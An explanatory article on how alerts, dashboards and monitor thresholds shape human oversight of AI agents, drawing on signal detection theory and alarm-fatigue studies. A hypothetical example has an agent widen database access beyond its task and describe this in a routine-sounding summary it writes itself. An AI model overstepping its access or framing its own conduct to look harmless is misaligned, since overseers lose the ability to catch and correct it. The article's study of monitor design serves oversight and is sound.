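# When AI systems design the alerts and dashboards their overseers rely on

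## How alerts and dashboards carry oversight, and how AI systems came to build them

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. The person with that duty is the overseer, and the AI system they have to judge is the overseen system. Lawmakers and standards bodies rely heavily on human oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) traces it through the European Union's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST and the OECD's AI principles.

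Watching many systems directly has become impractical. An AI agent, a program built around a language model that can run commands, edit files and send messages by itself, may work for hours and hand parts of the job to other agents. Its overseer instead uses an oversight interface, which consists of the alerts, summaries, dashboards and approval requests through which a person learns what the system did and responds. Engineers once designed these interfaces by themselves, but AI systems now do part of that work, including building some of the displays used to monitor AI systems.

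### From an event to a response

In a hypothetical case, an engineer asks an AI agent to fix a company's slow nightly sales report. At 2:14 a.m., the agent's script fails to read a customer database. The agent changes the access settings so that every account in the company can read the database, finishes the repair and leaves the settings that way. Whether anybody restricts access again depends on whether and how information about the change reaches the engineer.

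The event first has to appear in the raw record, the unedited log of what the system did. A designer decides what goes in the log. A log of every command and its effects will include the new access setting, but a log of only the names of the scripts the agent ran will have a line such as "ran fix_report" and nothing about customer data.

The next step is detection, in which a monitor scores how suspicious each item in the record looks. The monitor may be a list of fixed rules or another language model. The designer chooses which parts of the record it receives and what counts as suspicious. The alert threshold is the score at which the monitor notifies a person. If the access change scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the engineer gets an alert with a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.7 the change stays in a log that nobody has a reason to open.

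If the score passes the threshold, the alert could appear as a message on the engineer's phone, a row on a dashboard or half a sentence in a morning summary. The designer picks its place, order, colour and wording, and how many clicks it takes to get from the alert to the raw record behind it.

The overseer carries out the remaining steps, but the designer still influences them. When the engineer opens the dashboard at nine and finds forty rows, position and colour affect whether the engineer notices the right one. Wording affects interpretation. "Permissions updated to complete task" and "Agent opened customer records to all staff" are both true descriptions of the same change, but the first looks routine and the second looks like a problem. The response depends partly on the controls beside the row. With a button that restores the old settings, the engineer can fix the problem in seconds.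 If the only button is "dismiss", the engineer has to find out who owns the database and may well leave the problem until the afternoon.

The chance that a bad event gets a proper response can be written as P = r × d × n × i × a, where r is the chance that the raw record captures the event, d that its score passes the threshold, n that the overseer notices the alert, i that the overseer interprets it correctly, and a that the overseer then acts. Each factor assumes that the earlier steps went well. If, for illustration, every factor is 0.9, P is about 0.59, so roughly four bad events in ten get no proper response even though no single step looks weak. Improving a dashboard doesn't help with an event that never entered the record, and an overseer who receives no alert can't tell whether nothing bad happened or the monitor missed something.

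Much of what a designer can change in a display falls under salience, framing and attention demand. Salience is how strongly an item draws attention relative to its surroundings. A red row stands out among thirty-nine grey ones but not among thirty-nine other red ones. Framing is how the same facts are worded, grouped or scaled, where this changes people's judgement. "The agent followed policy in 99.2% of its actions" and "the agent broke policy 8 times in 1,000 actions" give the same rate, but a reader may well find the second more worrying. Attention demand is the number, timing and length of the items an interface gives a person to examine. Reviewing twelve log extracts in one batch demands attention differently from reviewing the same twelve spread over a day, each interrupting other work. Salience mostly affects whether the overseer notices something, framing mostly affects how they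 interpret it, and attention demand limits the time they have for both.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish "control" from "oversight", terms people often use interchangeably, and call the two together "supervision". Control is operational. It acts before or during the system's work to prevent failures. Oversight either comes after the fact or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them and create incentives against future ones. For example, a rule that stopped the agent from touching access settings would be control, while the row on the dashboard the next morning is part of oversight.

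Manheim and Homewood class anomaly detection as passive oversight because nobody watches continuously, but a person gets an alert and can then intervene through a control. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs a control in the end, so the engineer's alert is worth little without the button that restores the settings. An approval request, which holds an agent until a person decides, is closer to control. But they warn that human involvement is superficial when a person merely confirms what a process has already settled and the process leaves no room for that person's judgement.

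The distinction between oversight and control is less firm than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector, which can be described as two systems, with the inspector overseeing the line, or as a single system that contains a human control. They say management should choose between these descriptions and record the choice along with the ways the arrangement can fail. The everyday meaning of oversight covers both, as does the idea of an oversight interface, since the same screen usually has the alerts and the buttons.

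Their account also shows why the interface matters so much. They argue that the ability to detect failures is the only ability that every form of oversight needs, and instruments often supply it. A car's speedometer, for example, measures speed better than the driver's own senses do. They list adequate interfaces among the conditions for effective human control, and alert fatigue among its failure modes. They also distinguish reviewers who miss a mistake because people are fallible from reviewers who miss it because they lack the understanding to recognise it. Further review helps catch lapses but does not make up for missing understanding. Likewise, if a summary leaves out the access change, a second overseer who relies on that summary will miss the change too.

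### AI systems as builders of the displays

The most detailed public evidence that AI systems do some of this design comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025. The figure covers all code and doesn't separate out monitoring tools. But dashboards and monitors are software too, so it would be odd if they were an exception.

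Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, studied the company's workforce using employment records, logs of AI use, output measures for several jobs, staff surveys, message patterns, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. They found that by August 2026, the agents that employees direct in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour of human work. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that this count adds up the hours of subagents, leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes and assumes a 40-hour week for each employee.

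The researchers then estimated how long a person would need just to read what the agents write. They counted each token (a word fragment, the unit in which a language model produces text) as 0.75 words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department.

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
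|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The last figure is per person, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). It corresponds to about 6.4 million words a week. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of them.

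People may not need to read everything an agent produces. Much of it is probably code or intermediate working, automated tests check some of it, and the reading speed of 250 words a minute applies to prose. The estimate measures only volume, so it does not show that anything important goes unread. But if people can read at most a tenth of what their agents produce, somebody or something has to choose that tenth, and that choice becomes a large part of oversight.

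There is pressure to make the selection quickly. Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input, according to the study reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The researchers call human attention the bottleneck. Hochstein sensibly notes that they do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm if the person is using the time to check its work. But a company that regards the waiting as waste has a reason to want shorter summaries and fewer questions.

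Employees responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes building tools that make agents' activity visible and monitoring chains of agents. Meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein gives 29% for infrastructure teams, the highest of any group. Since these are sessions with Claude, the model helped with the work. But the category also includes written skills for Claude, plans and reviews for other agents, and documentation of working methods. At most 22% of the spring 2026 sessions therefore went into displays, and the true share may be much smaller.

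Some staff in the study had set up an agent to triage the requests that other agents send to people. This agent influences which requests reach a person and in what order, so it in effect sets an alert threshold and affects which requests stand out. Hochstein quotes an engineer whose complaint shows why staff would want such an agent. One agent needs the equivalent of a juice box opened, another has the equivalent of a bleeding finger, and both requests arrive "with the same level of concern". When every message sounds urgent, the overseer has to open each one to find out which really are. Hochstein connects this with an older argument by Klein, Woods and colleagues that an automated agent needs a model of the people it works with before it can coordinate with them. A triage agent may relieve the engineer, but it moves the judgement of urgency to one more AI system. The engineer is badly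 placed to see that system's mistakes, because a request ranked too low looks the same to them as one that was never sent.

The study's findings may not generalize, because it covers one company, which sells the product in question and has rebuilt its work around it. Park notes that the company published charts and aggregate figures without the raw data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results. An automated classifier produced the figures for meta-work from a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, so the evidence on how people cope with unread output is based on very little text per chat. In an April 2026 survey, a fifth of the answers to an open question about daily work described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes, which is consistent with the classifier's results. *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) points out that this is a fifth of the answers, not of the staff.

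More important for oversight, none of the study's main measures tests whether people catch more or fewer faults with agent-built displays. In the closest comparison, which matched code by person, month and directory, engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code about as often as code they had written by hand. That is mildly reassuring, but people mostly revert code after finding something wrong with it, so the comparison is weak evidence about faults that nobody noticed.

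There is less evidence from outside the AI laboratories. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), three of the same four researchers interviewed people at 58 companies and heard that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. This sample is wider, but all 58 companies are Anthropic customers that use Claude. Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, a promotional article about the messaging company Slack, describes an employee there who starts Monday with a daily briefing built by an agent and a recap of the previous week's workshops, with some items already flagged for escalation. The article shows that such displays exist outside the laboratories, but not how common they are.

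### Who designs for whom

AI-built displays differ in how closely the designer is related to the system being displayed. In the closest case, an AI system designs the display of its own conduct. A common example is an agent that ends a job with a summary of what it did. In the invented case above, the agent could easily have written "Permissions updated to complete task" itself, and it would then have chosen both the facts and the framing by which the engineer judges it. A model that works on the tools meant to evaluate it is in a similar position.

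A system may also design the display for another copy of itself. The copy has its own instructions and no memory of the work under review, but it has the same training and may share the same blind spots. Much of Anthropic's code review works this way. An automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the change can enter the codebase, and Claude has written most of those changes. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. However, Anthropic credits the code in that test to its engineers, so the test mainly shows that Claude can find people's mistakes. It doesn't establish how well one copy of Claude finds the mistakes of another.

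Finally, a system may design displays about something unrelated to it, such as another developer's model, a server or a person's work. Fast Company Middle East describes one such tool, which Mark Pike, a lawyer at Anthropic, built with Claude in one afternoon. A colleague pastes in a draft, and the tool checks it against a legal framework that Pike defined, flags issues by level of risk and posts a summary. The tool reports on the colleague's work, which has no obvious connection to Claude. If the colleague wrote the draft with Claude's help, however, one copy of the model is again reporting on the work of another, and the flag looks the same. To tell these arrangements apart, an overseer would need to know which model built the display and which model did the work it describes.

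## Why most alerts about rare events are false, and who chooses the threshold

No alert threshold sorts an AI agent's actions perfectly, because some harmless actions look suspicious and some harmful ones look ordinary. Signal detection theory describes the resulting mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to people who oversee AI systems. It describes them as gathering cues about a system's behaviour until they have enough evidence to step in. When monitoring software is also used, the software and the overseer are both detectors, each with its own threshold.

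### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a company collects a month of its monitor's suspicion scores and later establishes which actions did harm. If it charts how common each score is among harmless actions and among harmful ones, the harmless actions form a hump at the low end and the harmful actions form an overlapping hump further up. The alert threshold is a vertical line through the chart. A harmful action that scores above the threshold is a hit, and one that scores below it is a miss. A harmless action that scores above it is a false alarm, and one that scores below it is a correct rejection. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into hits but also turns some correct rejections into false alarms.

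The theory separates a detector's sensitivity from its criterion. Sensitivity is how far apart the humps are relative to their width. The criterion is where the line stands, so a monitor's alert threshold is its criterion. If both humps are bell curves of the same width, sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H, the hit rate, is the share of harmful actions that raise an alert, and F, the false alarm rate, is the share of harmless actions that do. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. A better model or a fuller log can raise d′, but moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged and only reduces misses by adding false alarms, or the reverse.

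The timing of an alert also affects how often it is false, as Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) explain in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. A system that warns of collisions early has to predict where aircraft will go, so it raises false alarms about planes that were going to turn anyway. A later warning is more accurate but may leave no time to act. Monitoring AI agents involves a similar tradeoff. An alert before a command runs can prevent harm, but the monitor can't yet observe the command's effects.

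### Two monitors and five harmful actions

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 5 are harmful, and the company can choose between two monitors.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| True alerts a day | 4.5 | 3 |
| False alarms a day | about 200 | about 10 |
| Alert precision | 2.2% | 23% |

A false alarm rate of 2% sounds low, but it applies to 9,995 harmless actions, while the hit rate of 90% applies to only five harmful ones. If p is the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, then

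precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

When p is 0.0005, even Monitor B's alerts are false about three times in four. For half of Monitor A's alerts to be true at the same hit rate, it would have to raise false alarms on no more than about one in 2,200 harmless actions.

Researchers on warning systems have known for decades that alerts about rare events are often false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued that a low base rate can leave a car's collision warnings with poor precision despite a high hit rate and a low false alarm rate. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) showed the effect of the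 base rate in a laboratory simulation, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. They used an alarm system with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, and varied only how often faults occurred. Its precision was 10% when about one item in twenty was faulty and 90% when about four in five were.

Low precision also occurs outside the laboratory. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 11 months of short-term conflict alerts in West African upper airspace. These alerts warn that two aircraft may come too close. Expert reviewers judged 313 of the 315 to be false.

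Drawing on research on car warnings, Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest defining the dangerous event more broadly, for example as two aircraft coming too close rather than colliding. This raises both the base rate and precision. An AI monitor could likewise count an alert about any unapproved change to access settings as true, whether or not data leaked. But if the monitor sends the same alerts as before, relabelling them saves the overseer no work. It helps only if the overseer wants to hear about the additional events.

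### Whose costs set the threshold

Monitors A and B have almost identical sensitivity, with d′ at about 3.34 for both. On the bell-curve assumption, B is A with a stricter threshold, so choosing between them means choosing which errors to accept.

Signal detection theory has a formula for the best criterion. For any score, the likelihood ratio is how much more common that score is among harmful actions than among harmless ones. A monitor should raise an alert when this ratio is at least

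β = ((1 − p) / p) × ((V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M))

The first part is the odds that an action is harmless, here 1,999 to 1. In the second part, V_CR is the value of a correct rejection, C_FA the cost of a false alarm, V_H the value of a hit and C_M the cost of a miss. β rises when harm is rarer, which calls for a stricter threshold, and falls when C_M is higher.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the stakes that would justify a given threshold. A's threshold corresponds to a β of about 3.6, which is right for somebody with about 550 times as much at stake in a harmful action as in a harmless one. B's corresponds to a β of about 115, which is right for somebody with about 17 times as much at stake in a harmful action.

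Suppose that a designer and an overseer agree that each missed action takes an hour and a half to repair, and for simplicity that correct decisions have no value of their own. The overseer loses five minutes to every false alarm, so a miss is 18 times as bad as a false alarm and the overseer should want B's threshold. The designer doesn't handle the alerts and counts each false alarm as a ten-second nuisance. This makes a miss 540 times as bad, so the designer should choose A's threshold. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and they agree about how bad the harm is.

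Designers tend to set thresholds low. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, attribute this to the fact that designers usually assume misses are worse than false alarms. Allendoerfer and colleagues give the same reason for air traffic control, where a miss could mean a collision. A company that regards its agents' waiting time as waste could instead set thresholds high.

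Biologists describe something similar in animals. According to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a caller's best threshold for sounding the alarm differs from the one that would make its calls most reliable, because missing a predator and fleeing from nothing harm the caller to different degrees. Species that eavesdrop therefore rely on a threshold suited to the caller's risks. An overseer with no control over the alert threshold is in much the same position, whether a person or an AI system designed the alerts.

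### How people respond to alerts that are usually false

The formula treats a hit as a success, as if every alert got a response, but people respond to unreliable alerts much less consistently. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested people with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none.

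If the share of alerts that overseers respond to equals the share that are true, Monitor B prevents more harm than Monitor A, even though it detects less. Monitor A raises 4.5 true alerts a day and people respond to 2.2% of them, which stops about 0.1 harmful actions a day, or one every ten days. Monitor B raises 3 true alerts a day and people respond to 23% of them, which stops about 0.7 harmful actions a day, seven times as many.

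This calculation assumes that overseers can't tell true alerts from false ones before responding, that their response rate equals the precision, and that a response always stops the harm. The second assumption affects the comparison most. A stops more harm than B whenever people respond to A's alerts at more than two thirds of the rate at which they respond to B's. If they respond to every alert, A stops 4.5 harmful actions a day and B stops 3, but at five minutes per alert, A takes 17 hours of work a day and B about 65 minutes. An overseer with time for only 13 alerts a day, picked at random, would stop about 0.3 harmful actions with A and all 3 that B detects with B. An overseer who ignores any monitor whose alerts are mostly false would stop none with either.

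Matching does not maximize the number of correct decisions. When 25% of alarms are true, ignoring them all gives 75% correct decisions, while responding to a random quarter gives 62.5%. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* discusses one explanation for matching, that people expect sequences to contain patterns and keep looking for them. But counting correct decisions would be a poor rule for overseers because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. At A's precision of 2.2%, responding to every alert is worthwhile if missing a harmful action is more than about 44 times as bad as making a needless check.

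Manzey and colleagues found that average response rates can hide large differences between people. In their first experiment, 56 students did arithmetic while supervising quality control in a simulated chemical plant. They knew how reliable the alarms were but could not check individual ones. By the second block of trials, students whose alarms were 10% precise responded to about 16% of them, which looks like matching their response rate to the alarms' precision. However, among the 35 students whose alarms were at most 50% precise, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and 3 responded to practically all. A company with a single overseer therefore can't rely on the average to predict how that person will respond.

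In the next experiment, 80 students could check an alarm against the underlying data, which took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. The "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore alarms after many false ones, almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time, though they did less of the other task. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference in a third experiment, with 60 students. A fourth, also with 60, added another task, and students with the least reliable alarms again ignored most of them. Workload evidently affects how people respond to alarms, as do habits that form over longer periods than these short sessions.

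This is fairly good evidence that an oversight interface should provide a quick route from each alert to the raw record. It is weaker evidence that people would keep checking Monitor A's alerts, because even the least reliable alarms in the study were 10% precise, more than four times as precise as A's. The checks in the study also settled every case with certainty, whereas an overseer may still be unsure after reading a log extract.

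For alarms that nobody can check, Manzey and colleagues instead suggest automating the response when precision is above 50%, since people comply nearly every time anyway. When precision is lower and misses are dangerous, they recommend a binding rule to act on every alarm, like the one pilots follow for collision warnings. An AI company could have each of Monitor A's alerts pause the agent automatically, but that would cause about 200 needless pauses a day.

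A display can also show how highly the monitor scored each action. Because A and B differ only in threshold, a dashboard could show B's 13 alerts in red and A's other 191 in amber. The red group would contain 3 harmful actions and the amber group 1.5. The overseer could then read the red rows first and decide how far into the amber ones to go, and so make part of the threshold decision that would otherwise be the designer's. Evidence for graded alerts is mixed. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend them, and Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which graded alerts improved decisions when people had no other information. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from three levels over two.

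### Trusting silence

Overseers also respond to the absence of alerts. Manzey and colleagues credit the psychologist Joachim Meyer with distinguishing compliance, which is acting on an alert, from reliance, which is not intervening when there is no alert. According to Meyer, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. The four experiments by Manzey and colleagues support this separation, although they cite other studies in which false alarms also reduced reliance.

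Students who could check silent cases did so more often when the system missed more faults. When silence was right 98% of the time, they almost never checked, but when it was right 93% of the time, they checked about 40% of silent cases. With the extra task, they checked about 9%. These students had learned from feedback how often the system missed faults, but overseers of AI agents seldom get such feedback. Monitor B misses two harmful actions a day, 40% of the total, yet its silence is still right 99.98% of the time, so overseers could continue to rely on it heavily.

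Wickens and Colcombe's experiments are the best argument here for tolerating false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while they watched a traffic display for conflicts. The automated alerts were right about 75% of the time. In one experiment misses and false alarms were equally common, and in the other there were four false alarms for every miss. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alerts less, but they tracked the target better and detected conflicts more accurately. The researchers concluded that systems prone to misses are worse. However, this result doesn't apply to rare events, because about half of the aircraft in these experiments were on a conflict course. Lowering the threshold therefore cut precision only from 78% to 72%, while moving from B's threshold to A's cuts it from 23% to 2.2%.

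The same caution applies to a widely used rule of thumb about when automated aids stop helping. Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed 16 studies that compared people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored 35 comparisons by whether the aid helped or hurt and fitted a line to the scores. People tended to do better without the aid when it was right less than 70% of the time, the point where the line crossed zero (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis with a partly different set of 12 studies and used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They put the crossover at 65%, with a wider interval of 39% to 72%. The exact figure is uncertain, partly because all the harmful effects in their data came from two studies by one research group.

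Accuracy is also a poor guide to monitors of rare events, because it counts correct rejections. Monitor A makes the right decision on 98% of actions and Monitor B on 99.9%, but a monitor that never raised an alert would beat both, with 99.95%. Rein and colleagues found that a tool for predicting aircraft conflicts passed the 65% mark when they counted a large set of correct rejections and fell short when they counted none. Precision avoids this problem, but they found no reliable link between an aid's precision and its benefit across the studies. Because the studies varied widely in task and participants, this is weak evidence against such a link.

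### Missing what is rare

Rarity affects the person as well as the monitor. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. A natural explanation from signal detection theory is that people who rarely find anything come to require stronger evidence before reporting a target. This matches the formula for β, which gives a higher threshold when the base rate falls and the costs stay the same.

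About one in 45 of Monitor A's alerts is a real problem, compared with about one in four of Monitor B's. If reading logs were like searching images for tools, an overseer who conscientiously opened all of A's alerts might still dismiss between a sixth and a third of the harmful actions. This is only a rough indication, because a harmful command in a log may be easier or harder to spot than a knife in an image of a bag. Still, it means that ordering overseers to open every alert would not by itself restore A's advantage.

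### The "cry wolf" dispute in air traffic control

The strongest challenge to the "cry wolf" account comes from a study of air traffic controllers at work. Allendoerfer and colleagues compared 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what US controllers said at the time. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in centres that handle cruising traffic and 44% at facilities nearer airports. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the official term for letting aircraft come too close, which suggests that controllers were not neglecting them. When controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. The researchers estimated that 81 to 87% of the conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning they were technically valid but gave the controller no useful information.

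In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a "cry wolf" effect in 495 alerts, of which 45% were false. The false share ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that got no response, but they found no sign that controllers there ignored true alerts or took longer to respond. They concluded that the alert rules needed no major change. Allendoerfer and colleagues, by contrast, urged the aviation agency to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority because they might desensitise controllers.

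The disagreement is partly about what the data could reveal. The aviation agency commissioned the study by Allendoerfer and colleagues after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna, in which controllers seemed not to have noticed or properly answered an alert. Yet none of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the study's wider sample ended in an operational error. Even a thousand ordinary alerts can show only that controllers usually cope, and can't rule out the occasional failure that causes an accident. The record also includes at least one sign of serious annoyance. Accident investigators found that someone at one facility had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

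The more important difference from the laboratory is that controllers don't depend on the alert. They constantly watch the aircraft on radar, so they often know about a conflict first and can judge an alert at a glance. In this they resemble the students who could check alarms, and neither group showed much of a "cry wolf" effect under moderate workload. The controllers' alerts were also right more than half the time in the study by Wickens and colleagues, far more often than Monitor A's or Monitor B's.

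An engineer whose agents produce 424 hours of reading a week has no equivalent of an air traffic controller's radar screen. An alert is usually the first the engineer hears of what the agents did, and judging it means opening a log of unfamiliar work. Wickens and colleagues found that even controllers relied more on the alert system and complied less with its alerts when a conflict was hard to visualise from the flight paths.

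## What repeated alerts and approval requests do to people

Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts after many false or unimportant ones. Manzey and colleagues ran short laboratory sessions, but an overseer of AI agents may answer the same kinds of alerts and approval requests for months.

The term "alert fatigue" describes an outcome rather than a cause, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it, as *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) points out. People's own reports of fatigue can be misleading. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported no fatigue, because staff there had stopped relying on the alerts.

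At least three processes can make people respond less to alerts. In learned discounting, people learn that alerts rarely lead to anything and respond less, as most participants did in the study by Bliss and colleagues. In habituation, people's response to something weakens because it repeats unchanged, which can happen even if every alert is correct. In overload, alerts arrive faster than a person can deal with them, whether or not they are correct or familiar.

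Each process calls for a different remedy. Suppose that after a long day the engineer dismisses a true alert about open customer records. If the cause is learned discounting, the engineer needs a monitor that is right more often, and a new colour scheme will do no lasting good. If the cause is habituation, changing the alert's appearance should help at once. If it is overload, the engineer should respond properly to the same unchanged alert on a quieter day. Workplaces rarely change accuracy, appearance or workload alone, so most of the evidence fits more than one cause.

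### Alarms in hospitals

Hospitals have the best records of the alerts people face. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco over 31 days. There were 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 of the alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even true alarms often needed no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

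Some of the noise came from the hospital's own settings. The manufacturer's default alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, is a silent text message, but the hospital had made it beep. Patients with persistent atrial fibrillation then set it off repeatedly. Drew and colleagues recommend sounding it only when the rhythm starts or stops. A monitor for AI agents could likewise send one alert when a database becomes open to all staff and another when somebody removes that access, rather than one for every query in between.

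*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), by Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, reports on how nurses at a children's hospital responded to alarms. The researchers put up to six cameras in patients' rooms, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and classified 5,070 alarms. An alarm was actionable if it was valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Among alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were not actionable. The researchers then timed how long nurses took to look in on a patient after a potentially critical alarm that sounded with no clinician in the room. They grouped these times by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

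| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Minutes until half of alarms had a response | Minutes until three quarters had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 |
| Ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| Ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| Ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 |

On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, and it was lowest after the most alarms. The delay appeared among the slower responses, with a quarter of alarms going unanswered for nearly an hour. A company that tracked only its overseers' median response time could miss this kind of deterioration.

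The study can't establish that the earlier alarms caused the delays. It was too small to adjust for nurses' workload or for how ill each child was, and only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward came after 80 or more earlier ones. Nurses may also have been right to wait. If a child's monitor had gone off 80 times because the child kept kicking, the next alarm probably had the same cause.

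A later study by the same team, based on more than 500 hours of video of 38 nurses, gives some clues about causes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded faster when they had only one patient, which fits overload. They also responded faster after an alarm that had needed intervention. This fits learned discounting, but nurses may also watch a patient more closely after that patient has needed help. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster, perhaps because they had had less time to learn how seldom alarms matter. Nurses also responded faster to alarms for lethal rhythms, so they had not become numb to alarms in general.

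*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compares two explanations for alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation, which is the paper's term for habituation. It uses the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013, with about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. If overload was the problem, clinicians with more work, more complex patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. If desensitisation was the problem, clinicians should accept a new reminder often at first and less often over time.

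The number of patients clinicians saw made no measurable difference to how many reminders they accepted, but each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year, and each five-percentage-point increase in this share went with a 10% drop in acceptance. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

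Of the six new reminders with enough data, only one had an early peak followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and late in the season many patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues concluded that the data supported overload, rather than desensitisation, as the explanation.

That conclusion is reasonable for these reminders but goes further than the data on two points. First, Ancker and colleagues count repeated reminders as a source of overload, but clinicians who keep seeing a reminder they have already rejected for good reason also learn to ignore reminders, which explains the result on repeats at least as well. Second, the new reminders appeared alongside dozens of others in a system that the clinics had used since 2003. If clinicians had already habituated to the window in which reminders appear, responses to a new one would show no early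 peak. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

The finding on repeats is the most useful for an oversight interface. If the engineer has reviewed and approved an access change, sending the same alert the next morning takes up their attention and teaches them to dismiss alerts about access. The interface could record the decision and raise the alert again only if something relevant changes, such as the type of data in the database.

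### Warnings that change their appearance

Brain imaging comes closer to isolating habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling with further viewings. People in a scanner have little chance to discover that a warning is false, so the drop is unlikely to come from learning to discount false warnings.

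The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time it is shown. People's response to it declined considerably less with repetition, both in the scanner and in a second experiment that tracked computer mouse movements. This is compatible with the finding on clinical reminders, because people can look closely at a reminder and still reject it. The scanner recorded how the brain processes an image over a single session, while the clinics recorded whether people followed advice over months.

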